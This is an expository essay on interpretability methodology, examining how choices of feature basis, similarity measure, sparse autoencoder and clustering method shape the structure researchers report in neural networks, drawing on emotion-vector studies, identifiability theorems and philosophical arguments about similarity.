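# How the choice of features can create the structure found in AI models

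## What a feature basis is and how it enters an analysis

Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, compute with long lists of unlabeled numbers. To describe these computations, researchers sort a model's parts or behaviors into clusters, types, dimensions and hierarchies. They first have to choose what to measure and which coordinates to use when comparing the measurements. The result of this choice is a feature basis, the set of directions, units or measured properties that an analysis uses to describe its objects. Some reported structures remain when the feature basis changes and others disappear, and researchers disagree about what to conclude in either case.

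*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a fairly typical example. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions. For each one, they had the model write short stories about a character who feels that emotion, twelve on each of 100 topics. They then ran the stories through the model, recorded its internal activity and reduced the recordings to one vector per emotion. The direction along which these vectors differ most runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at r = 0.81 with human ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is. The next direction accounts for 15% and correlates at r = 0.66 with human ratings of arousal, or intensity. Both correlations use only the 45 emotions that people had also rated in an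 earlier study.

The team made many choices in building these vectors. They chose the emotion words and had the model write the stories. They averaged the model's activity from the 50th token (word or word piece) of each story onward, then subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, enough of them to cover half of that text's variance. Most results come from one layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The team checked some of these choices and found that the results held without the neutral-text correction and that the arrangement was fairly stable from the early-middle layers on. They also expected that a simple text-embedding model might show something similar when applied to the same stories, or even to the emotion words alone. If so, the valence axis is a sanity check on the vectors and provides little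 information about Claude in particular.

Two later studies varied the choices. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each wrote a set of stories, and each model then processed both sets. Valence appeared every time, with a peak correlation between 0.72 and 0.83. Arousal reached at most 0.21 on the stories by Apertus, and 0.41 and 0.45 on the stories by Gemma, so the second axis depended mostly on which model had written the stories. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six emotions across three models and seven sources of text and images. It used a score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same internal arrangement. The median score was 0.99 for different models given the same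 material, and 0.90 for one model given different material. In the vectors from one collection of face photographs, disgust was closer to happiness.

### The tools and the choices in them

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and the network's individual units, or neurons, are the default axes of that space. A direction is any weighted combination of those axes, so one direction can involve thousands of neurons. Researchers who choose between studying neurons and studying directions are already choosing a basis.

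An analyst who knows what to look for usually trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from activation vectors. The analyst supplies the property and the labelled examples. Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction of greatest variance in a data set, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The analyst can still change the result, because variance depends on the inputs and on the scale of each coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of many. Its learned units are called latents. Each latent has a direction and an activation on every input, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. The analyst sets how many latents there are and how few may be active. There are usually more than *d* latents, on the theory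 that networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

Once the objects are vectors, they can be compared using a measure such as cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Clustering methods group vectors that lie close together. The common k-means method assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres. The analyst chooses *k* in advance, and the method returns *k* groups even if no gaps separate the data. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of *k* and showed the grouping for ten.

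How much the choice of axis can matter is visible in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which also starts from emotion vectors. There the first principal component alone correlates with valence at 0.89. A regression that mixes several components to match the valence scores raises this to 0.97. The vectors are the same in both cases. In the second, however, the analyst has selected the direction for its agreement with the scores, and some of the extra agreement is simply what the fitting bought. (The scores came from asking the model to rate each emotion word.)

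Behaviour has no built-in axes, so the analyst needs descriptors, which are properties chosen to describe a behaviour or a component before comparing it with others. Descriptors can be questionnaire items, test scores or text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate encoder model assigns to pieces of text. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorts 3,307 values from a language model's real conversations. It embeds them with one encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, groups them by k-means and builds a hierarchy with levels of 266, 26 and finally 5 clusters. The researchers chose the number of clusters at the top level.

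The choice of text embedding also determines which texts count as similar. An article about a business deal in Japan belongs with business news when sorted by topic and with news from Japan when sorted by country, but *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) points out that a generic encoder produces a single vector for both purposes. When asked to compare customer messages by emotion or by intent, such an encoder matched the request about half the time, no better than if it had ignored the request. *Taxi* (2026) describes a tool for sorting the recorded steps of AI agents. It treats any one taxonomy as "one lens" on the data, and the tool lets users define groups by embeddings, text patterns or a model's judgement.

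Changing the descriptor does not always change the result. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) maps what different model families write when given no topic: science and technology for GPT-OSS, religion for DeepSeek, and multiple-choice exam questions for Qwen. Redrawing the map with a second encoder left the regions and their relative positions much the same. This rules out a quirk of one encoder, but both were general-purpose and may well measure similarity in much the same way.

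### Same outputs, different angles

We can show the dependence exactly with activation vectors. Suppose the next layer reads three points, P = (1, 1), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), with weights (1, 1), so it adds each point's coordinates. If we triple the first coordinate of every point and divide the first weight by three, the layer's outputs stay the same, but the angles between P and the other two vectors change.

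| Coordinates | P | Q | R | Weights | Outputs for P, Q, R | cos(P, Q) | cos(P, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| First tripled | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/3, 1) | 2, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Second tripled | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 1/3) | 2, 1, 1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

A clustering method would group P with Q in the middle row and with R in the bottom row, and the outputs give no reason to prefer either grouping.

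Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved the general version for a kind of recommender system. The model approximates X, a table of which users chose which items, by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item embeddings and the rows of XA are the user embeddings. Replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, rescales each embedding dimension separately. Every prediction stays the same, because (AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. But the cosines between items depend on D, and training does not determine D if it penalises only the size of the product ABᵀ.

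When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, while another gives graded similarities, even though the predictions are identical. In a simulation by Steck and colleagues with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, three reasonable rescalings of one trained model also gave very different pictures of which items belong together. The cosines are unique, however, when training penalises the two factors separately, because the solution is then unique up to rotation. It remains open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

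Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extended the argument to hidden layers and to any invertible matrix D, with the next layer's weights W replaced by WD⁻¹. "Gauge freedom" is a physics term for a choice of coordinates that has no observable effect. In a small image classifier, pure rotations changed no angles. When Cain stretched some directions up to twenty times as much as others, about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour, but the predictions were identical.

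### How far normalisation removes the problem

Steck and colleagues themselves suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, develops this suggestion and attributes the problem to the training objective. If training forces every embedding to have length one, rescaling the solution will generally break that constraint, so the optimiser cannot choose freely among rescaled solutions. Normalising after training does not help, because the rescaling has already changed the vectors' directions. Bouhsine accepts that the criticism applies in three cases: recommenders trained on plain dot products, deep networks whose layers each acquire their own implicit scaling, and any embeddings normalised only after training. It does not apply to contrastive models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions using normalised vectors.

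This is mostly right, but the proof has a gap because it assumes that stretching one axis can't offset shrinking another. A rescaling can therefore keep every vector at length one even when the vectors have components along the rescaled axes. For example, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are unit vectors at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length one, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5.

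Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) state the missing condition in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*. The embeddings must be varied enough that the only symmetric matrix M with xᵀMx = 0 for every embedding x is the zero matrix. Adding (1, 0) as a third vector to the two-vector example satisfies this condition. A large and mixed collection of embeddings probably satisfies it too, at least within the dimensions the collection uses.

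Even then, normalisation fixes only angles. Zhao and Li (2026) show in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that such an embedding can still be rotated freely, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Gupta and colleagues found this in practice when they compared separately trained CLIP-type models. The two embeddings of the same image had a cosine near zero, and applying one fitted rotation raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation, fitted only on images, also aligned the text embeddings. Fixing the axes requires a further convention. In Zhao and Li's setting, a strict form of whitening, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and fixes their variances, determines the axes up to order and sign, provided no two are equally strong. Cain also recommends whitening as an explicitly chosen coordinate system.

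The same cosine can also mean different things in different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) normalised the vectors of six text encoders and compared their cosines with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a rating of 0.763 in one encoder and 0.189 in another. The encoders mostly ranked the pairs alike, although any two encoders disagreed about which of two sentence pairs ranked higher in 8% to 15% of comparisons. A cluster boundary set at a fixed cosine therefore corresponds to different human ratings in different encoders.

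It is less clear what this implies for the activation vectors inside a language model, where most of the disputed structures come from. Language models are transformers, networks in which each layer takes a normalised copy of a shared vector, the residual stream, as input and adds its result back to that vector. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) identifies which rotations of the residual stream's coordinates leave the model's outputs unchanged. With the type of normalisation used in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, only reorderings and sign flips do, so coordinate 17 of one model may be minus coordinate 203 of an equivalent one. If one first folds the normalisation's learned scale factors into the neighbouring weights, any rotation leaves the outputs unchanged. All of these changes preserve the angles between vectors, and they do not include tripling a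 coordinate.

The full freedom does exist inside attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) locates the exact continuous symmetries there. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that they arise because a head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, so the head's individual value directions are not unique. The three-point example applies almost unchanged to those vectors.

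Two further results limit the reassurance that Sweeney's theorem offers. An analyst who has only a model's outputs can determine less than one who has the weights. For a class of models that includes GPT-style ones, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) states that the outputs determine the representations only up to an invertible linear map, so the angles between representations are not identifiable from the outputs. Even angles that the architecture preserves may be the wrong thing to measure. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) took 128 random entities from the database Wikidata and found that even unrelated ones looked similar under the ordinary inner product, because all the vectors shared one dominant direction. Under a different inner product, the angles in the same network centred near 90 degrees, so whether unrelated entities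 looked similar depended on which inner product the analyst chose.

### Dependent on the basis, or false

A claim about structure can depend on the basis and still be true. In the table above, "P is closer to Q than to R" holds in the middle row and fails in the bottom one. The claim is sound when it specifies the coordinates, and wrong only if someone presents it as a fact about what the network computes. The choice of coordinates doesn't affect claims about outputs, so "P produces twice the output of Q" is true in every row and "Q and R produce different outputs" is false in every row.

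The emotion studies include real cases of vectors that correspond despite a low cosine. Xing and colleagues derived one vector for each emotion from stories and another from face photographs. Within one model, the two had a cosine of only 0.15 to 0.31, so by that measure they were mostly different. Yet steering with either vector, which means adding it to the model's activations to change its behaviour, similarly shifted the model's reading of a face towards that emotion. Between two of the models, the matching vectors had a cosine near zero. A map fitted on generic photographs, without using the emotion vectors, raised the average to 0.47, and vectors carried across by such maps still steered the second model.

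The same mistake is possible with PCA. In Gemma, van der Ben and colleagues saw the correlation between the first principal component and valence collapse around layer 18, while the overall arrangement of the 171 emotions hardly changed from one layer to the next. Gemma probably still represented valence, but no longer along the direction of greatest variance, which is the only direction a first principal component can capture.

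## The view that networks have features of their own

Many interpretability researchers think that a trained network has a definite set of features, whatever coordinates an analyst uses. On this view, a good method recovers those features without mixing them together.

The case for this view starts from how activation vectors are distributed. Take P = (1, 1), Q = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1) from the earlier table, and suppose that every input produces a positive multiple of one of them. The data then lie along three rays. Tripling the first coordinate changes the angles between the rays, but not the number of rays or which inputs share each one. Describing inputs by their ray therefore gives the same answer in every row of the table. The two neurons give a poorer description. The first responds to inputs of types P and Q and the second to types P and R, so describing an input of type P takes two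 numbers, while using its ray would take one.

### Linear representation and superposition

The general form of this idea is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions that add together. In symbols, the activation vector for an input *x* is

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

Each number zᵢ(x) measures how strongly feature *i* is present, for example how much a text is about cats, and aᵢ is that feature's direction. If the directions are the columns of a matrix A, then f(x) = Az(x).

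Under superposition, the number of features *M* can be much larger than the number of dimensions *d*. Only *d* directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, so a reading of one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. This interference stays small if few features are active at once, which is plausible for text because any one sentence touches on very few of the possible subjects.

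In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many features can fit in a given number of dimensions. They distinguish the claim that activation vectors are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear probe can read each feature back, which people often conflate. If at most *k* of *m* features are active, a nonlinear decoder needs a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k), while linear probes need roughly k² log m. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

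In their analysis, a probe for cats has to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves may be strongly correlated. Linear probes could perfectly separate a cat feature from a happiness feature even if the two pointed in similar directions. So even if the hypothesis is true, a high cosine between two feature directions need not mean that the features are related.

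If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an extreme example with two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They also warn that a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts doesn't prove superposition. Features at right angles also produce such neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, so neurons are the wrong units in that case too.

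Researchers usually use SAEs to find the directions instead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model then in production at Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many latents responded to a given concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Steering with a latent changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the latent's apparent meaning.

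### Why a sparse description can be unique

All of this is compatible with more than one set of features. As in Cain's hidden layers, any invertible matrix R gives another exact description, here with directions AR and strengths R⁻¹z(x). Sparsity restricts the choice of R, because R⁻¹z(x) will usually have many more non-zero entries than z(x). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem.

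Their postulate is that f(x) = Az(x) holds exactly for every input, under three conditions:

- Every column of A has length one.
- The entries of z(x) are never negative, and at most K of them are non-zero.
- For every vector *v* with at most 2K non-zero entries, Av is at least γ times as long as *v*, where γ is a fixed positive number.

The last condition ensures that the features can be recovered. Two different K-sparse vectors differ in at most 2K entries, so A maps them to different activation vectors.

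The theorem also requires that, for every set of K features, the inputs using only those features produce combinations of values too varied to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If two features always occurred in the same proportion, nobody could tell them apart. This requirement is strong, since no collection of texts combines every possible set of K concepts.

Suppose another dictionary meets the same kind of conditions and also reproduces f exactly, with M′ features in total and at most K′ per input. Peng and colleagues prove that K′ cannot be less than K, and that if M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are identical apart from the order of their features. They also prove that a dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2K of them on some input. The neurons in the example above use exactly this minimum, since they replace three directions with two,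 and inputs of type P then need two features instead of one. For almost every choice of directions, the minimum is much higher. Another bound in the same work shows that in 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer features would need at least 309 of them on some input.

The proof compares subspaces. Each input that uses a given set of K original features is also a combination of K′ directions from the rival dictionary, which has only finitely many sets of K′ directions. Because the inputs are rich, the span of one of these sets must contain the whole space spanned by the K features, so K′ is at least K. If both dictionaries have the same M and K, the two spaces are the same. The spaces spanned by two sets of K features that share only feature *i* then have just one line in common, and this line must be a direction in both dictionaries.

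To rule out a smaller rival, Peng and colleagues link each original direction to the rival directions needed to write it. By Hall's marriage theorem, each original direction can be paired with a different rival direction if every group of original directions is linked to at least as many rival directions as it has members. The researchers show that this condition holds for groups of up to 2K and that, if K′ < 2K, it then holds for groups of any size. The rival therefore has at least M directions. Peng and colleagues also verified their theoretical results in the proof checker Lean.

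The theorem singles out the most economical exact description, but it doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use K or more features per input. Calling the features in that description the network's own assumes that economy is the right standard, which is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### What an undersized dictionary should find

A real SAE has too few latents and is trained on only some of the possible data. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove the "recovery principle": as an SAE grows, it recovers more of the original, or "atomic", features, starting with the most common. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature *i* is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all features beyond the *m* most common. An SAE with *m* latents recovers feature *i* whenever pᵢ ≥ C·T(m), where the constant C doesn't depend on *m* or M. This result requires that the SAE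 allow K active latents and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, and that each feature sometimes occur without each of the others.

They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day. If this person had a very small vocabulary, it might be useful to invent the word "sidewalktree". But a tree on its own would then be a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The separate words are better once the vocabulary has room for them and the two things sometimes appear apart.

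The guarantee covers few features. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number covered is proportional to √m, so the share of the dictionary covered shrinks as m grows. In simulations, the share was much larger.

A modified version covers hierarchies, in which a child feature such as "dog" never occurs without its parent "pet". It guarantees only that some latent will be active on the right inputs. The directions remain partly undetermined, because one can subtract some of the pet direction from the dog direction and compensate by raising the strength of "pet" whenever "dog" is active. This changes neither the activation vectors nor the inputs on which each feature is active. So the angle between the parent and child directions is not identifiable even when the postulate holds exactly.

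### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that large SAEs will recover both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested this on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They used about 90 million texts and SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents. They counted two latents as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and allowed each latent only one partner.

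In the SAEs of size 4,096, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE. Matching latents by their activations on the same texts, instead of by their directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents generally persisted more often than rare ones. The recovery principle predicts this, but so would most other accounts, because an SAE has more examples to learn a common direction from.

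For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, for which the median was 1%. PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because components with nearly equal variance can rotate into one another after a small change in the data. But chance can't explain the SAE matches, since random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. The SAEs clearly learned something in common, but it is harder to tell how much of it comes from the embedding model and how much from subjects that the collections share.

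The hierarchies were the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of species. At every level, average recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes. For some parent categories, recovery fell at intermediate sizes and rose again at larger ones. In the smallest Gemini SAE, the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of test words beginning with "ab". The best such latent was active on only 24% of them at size 2,048, and on 95% at size 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per text as the largest ones, so it was probably caused by too strict a limit on active latents.

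### If the postulate holds only approximately

Real activation vectors won't be exact sparse sums. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that if each vector is within a small distance ε of a sparse sum, any dictionary of the right size that fits equally well has nearly the same directions, apart from order and scale, with an error proportional to ε. They also don't need every set of K features to occur, only a suitable selection of sets, which makes the richness condition more believable. However, the number of samples they prove sufficient is very large, about two trillion for 64 directions with 8 active at a time, though far fewer would probably be enough.

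Current SAEs are probably not in this small-error range. Those of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance, so as much as 35% may be unexplained. The recovery principle allows for this remainder if it consists of rarer features, but neither theorem applies if the network also stores information in a form that is not sparse.

An SAE can also fit the data well without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and widely varying frequencies. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, the type Peng and colleagues used, recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of these were among the most frequent, much as the recovery principle predicts.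 In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and hierarchies to a larger synthetic model with 16,384 features, and none of the five types of SAE they tested recovered the features perfectly. One type improved its fit by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the true features.

The features were built in, so these failures are not evidence that features don't exist. But the failures make the view harder to refute, because its defenders can always blame a poor dictionary on the method.

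### The latents without a match

About 30% of the latents at size 4,096 had no match in at least one larger SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest that many such latents are "molecules", mixtures of features that often occur together. One latent in the Gemini SAE of size 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Its direction was close to a weighted sum of 17 directions from the largest SAE, which had separate latents for these subjects. The explanation is sensible, but it depends on the latents of the largest SAE being atomic, and some of those may be mixtures too.

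The simulations give some idea of what to expect if the postulate is true. With known features and the right sparsity, about 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. In the real models, only 60% to 66% persisted. The gap could be due to the wrong sparsity, a longer tail of rare features, or a postulate that is only partly true.

At size 32,768, fewer than half of the latents persisted, and for Gemini even a second SAE of the same size, trained from a different random seed, matched only 54.5% of them. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees nothing about rare features. But because the constant C is unknown, almost any rate of mismatch would be consistent with it. The unmatched latents could be evidence against the theory only if it predicted a specific rate.

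### From embedding models to chat models

Unlike an embedding model, a chat model holds a vector for every token in its inner layers, and later layers use these vectors to compute the next token. The vectors may well contain information that a summary of a text's meaning doesn't need, so the percentages above may not apply to them. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

Most of the evidence from inner layers is that people can interpret the latents and use them to change the model's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues found that this is not enough to show that the features are the network's own. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, they trained SAEs while holding the directions or the activation patterns at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Finding the same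 latents in SAEs of different sizes is a harder test in at least one respect, because directions frozen at separate random values would almost never match.

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio with similar directions, and a smaller SAE had a broader San Francisco latent. Peng and colleagues think these SAEs allowed too few active latents per token, so each landmark's latent also had to include the city. The theory predicts that if more latents could be active, the city would get its own latent and the landmarks' directions would become much less alike. Something similar happened in the Gemini SAEs, where the median cosine between latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.14 at size 32,768 to 0.01 at size 131,072.

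## The view that every classification depends on chosen descriptors

Philosophers and statisticians have long doubted that there is one correct way to divide a collection of objects into groups. Any two objects are alike in some respects and different in others, so the groups depend on which respects someone chooses to count. This argument applies to the latents and neurons studied in interpretability research as well as to animals.

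### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe gave the argument a mathematical form in 1969. Suppose there are *n* objects, and belonging to any given subset of them counts as a property, so that no property is favoured in advance. These properties include "is a swan" and "is either the duckling or the second swan". His ugly duckling theorem states that any two of the objects then share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

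The proof only requires counting. A property that objects *a* and *b* share is a subset containing both. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of that subset, so any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

If each non-empty subset of a duckling D and two swans S and T counts as a property, the properties are {D}, {S}, {T}, {D, S}, {D, T}, {S, T} and {D, S, T}. The swans share {S, T} and {D, S, T}. The duckling and S share {D, S} and {D, S, T}. Every pair shares two properties, so by this count the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other.

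To get a different answer, we have to weight the properties unequally. Let the similarity of two objects be the total weight of the properties they share. If every property has the same weight *w*, every pair scores 2ⁿ⁻²w. Leaving a property off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If {S, T} has a weight of 5 and every other property has a weight of 1, the swans score 6 and the other pairs score 2. If we move the 5 to {D, S}, which might be "hatched on this pond", the duckling and the first swan become the closest pair. Weights on the two-member subsets alone can produce any similarities we like.

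Counting only simple properties doesn't remove the dependence on chosen descriptors, because which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary. Suppose animal P is white and large, Q is white and small, and R is grey and large. Scored on "white" and "large", they are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the least similar pair is Q and R, which agree on neither property. If we replace "large" with "matching", which is true of an animal that is both white and large or neither, the scores become (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the least similar pair is P and R. Both vocabularies carry the same information, because "large" can be worked out from "white" and "matching", and "matching" from "white" and "large". "Matching" sounds contrived to us, but nobody knows in advance which properties are simple for a neural network.

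The theorem shows that a classification needs weights, but not that all weights are equally reasonable. The argument for sparse dictionaries is in effect an argument for one set of weights, which favours the properties that give the shortest descriptions.

### Goodman's objections and natural kinds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the same count in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). He considers weighting properties by importance, but argues that importance changes with context. At an airport, an onlooker may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination. In another example, two glasses hold a colourless liquid and a third holds a red one. The two colourless liquids look more alike, but if one is hydrochloric acid and the other is water, and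 the red liquid is dyed water, a thirsty person will group the two glasses of water together.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to a frame of reference. But unlike motion, similarity becomes redundant once we specify what it is relative to. Saying that two things are similar in both being red adds nothing to saying that both are red. By this standard, "these two latents are similar" is shorthand for a more specific statement, such as "their directions have a cosine of 0.8", and the specific statement is the one that needs defending.

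Another of Goodman's examples uses three disks. One is half red and half blue, the second half blue and half yellow, and the third half yellow and half red. Every pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, every pair in a cluster can be alike without the whole cluster having a common property that a label could describe.

W. V. Quine agreed that similarity depends on a standard, but thought that some standards are better than others. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes the sense of similarity as an animal endowment. Where it fits the regularities of nature well enough to support successful predictions, it is presumably a product of natural selection. It changes as a person matures, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory. This gives us some reason to trust our intuitions about animals and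 food, but much less reason to trust them about activation vectors, which our ancestors never had to sort.

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds explains why some groupings predict well. He describes a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Swans share much of their anatomy and behaviour because of common descent and interbreeding, so a few of these properties are a good guide to the rest. No single property has to be present in every swan, and the boundaries can be vague. This makes the account suitable for biological species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that because species evolve, it is hard to say where an ancestor ends and a new species begins.

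On either account, a good grouping lets us predict properties that weren't used to form it, as "swan" does and "either the duckling or the second swan" does not. I think this is a good answer to the claim that Watanabe's theorem makes classification arbitrary, though it doesn't settle which predictions matter.

### Three axioms for clustering

Even if everyone agrees on the distances between objects, the distances may not determine the groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a division into groups, and proved that none has all three of these properties:

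- **Scale invariance:** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- **Richness:** Every possible division is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** Shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups doesn't change the groups.

A short proof works for two or more points. Richness guarantees that some set of distances *d* puts all the points in one group, and that another set *e* puts each point in its own group. We can multiply *d* by a number large enough to make every distance greater than the corresponding one in *e*. Scale invariance means that the points still form one group. But we could also get these larger distances by increasing the distances in *e*, all of which are between groups. Consistency then requires each point to stay in its own group, which is a contradiction.

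A method can have any two of the properties. For example, a method that keeps joining the two nearest groups until *k* remain has every property except richness. If it stops at a fixed distance instead, it has every property except scale invariance. The distances don't determine which stopping rule to use, so the analyst has to choose one.

Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, argue that the contradiction comes mostly from the way Kleinberg set up the problem. If six tight groups are moved apart unevenly until they form three distant pairs, the division into six is no worse than before, but a division into three is now better. Consistency forbids the function from switching to it. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore state the axioms for a measure that scores any proposed division. Consistency then requires only that the score of the original division not get worse, and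 the three axioms are compatible.

The proof uses a measure called relative margin. It takes one point in each group as the centre and divides every other point's distance to the nearest centre by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the lowest average ratio that any choice of centres gives, and a lower score means a better grouping. Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged.

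So Kleinberg's theorem doesn't show that clustering is impossible or that clusters are unreal, but the revised axioms don't select one measure. Relative margin rewards closeness to a centre, while another measure from Ackerman and Ben-David rewards unbroken chains of neighbouring points. *Clustering - What Both Theoreticians and Practitioners are Doing Wrong* (2018) uses points spaced along a line to show how these aims can conflict. If close neighbours must always share a group, the whole line becomes one group, even though its ends are far apart. Group membership is transitive (if *x* is with *y* and *y* is with *z*, then *x* is with *z*) but similarity isn't, so any method has to separate some similar pairs or join some dissimilar ones.

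### How the SAE objective splits features

With SAEs, the analyst chooses less by hand, but the training objective still favours some descriptions over others. One result is feature splitting, where a small SAE may have a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for digits in base64, for letters in base64 and for base64 that encodes plain (ASCII) text. Another is feature absorption, where a latent for words starting with S stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific latent activates instead. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both effects from the training objective, though they can look like discoveries about how the network organises concepts.

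The objective is to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − Wz − b‖² + 2λ‖z‖₁.

Here *x* is an activation vector, the columns of W are the dictionary's unit-length directions, and *b* is a fixed offset. The strengths in *z* are never negative, so ‖z‖₁ is their sum. The first term penalises errors, the second penalises total strength, and λ sets the balance between them.

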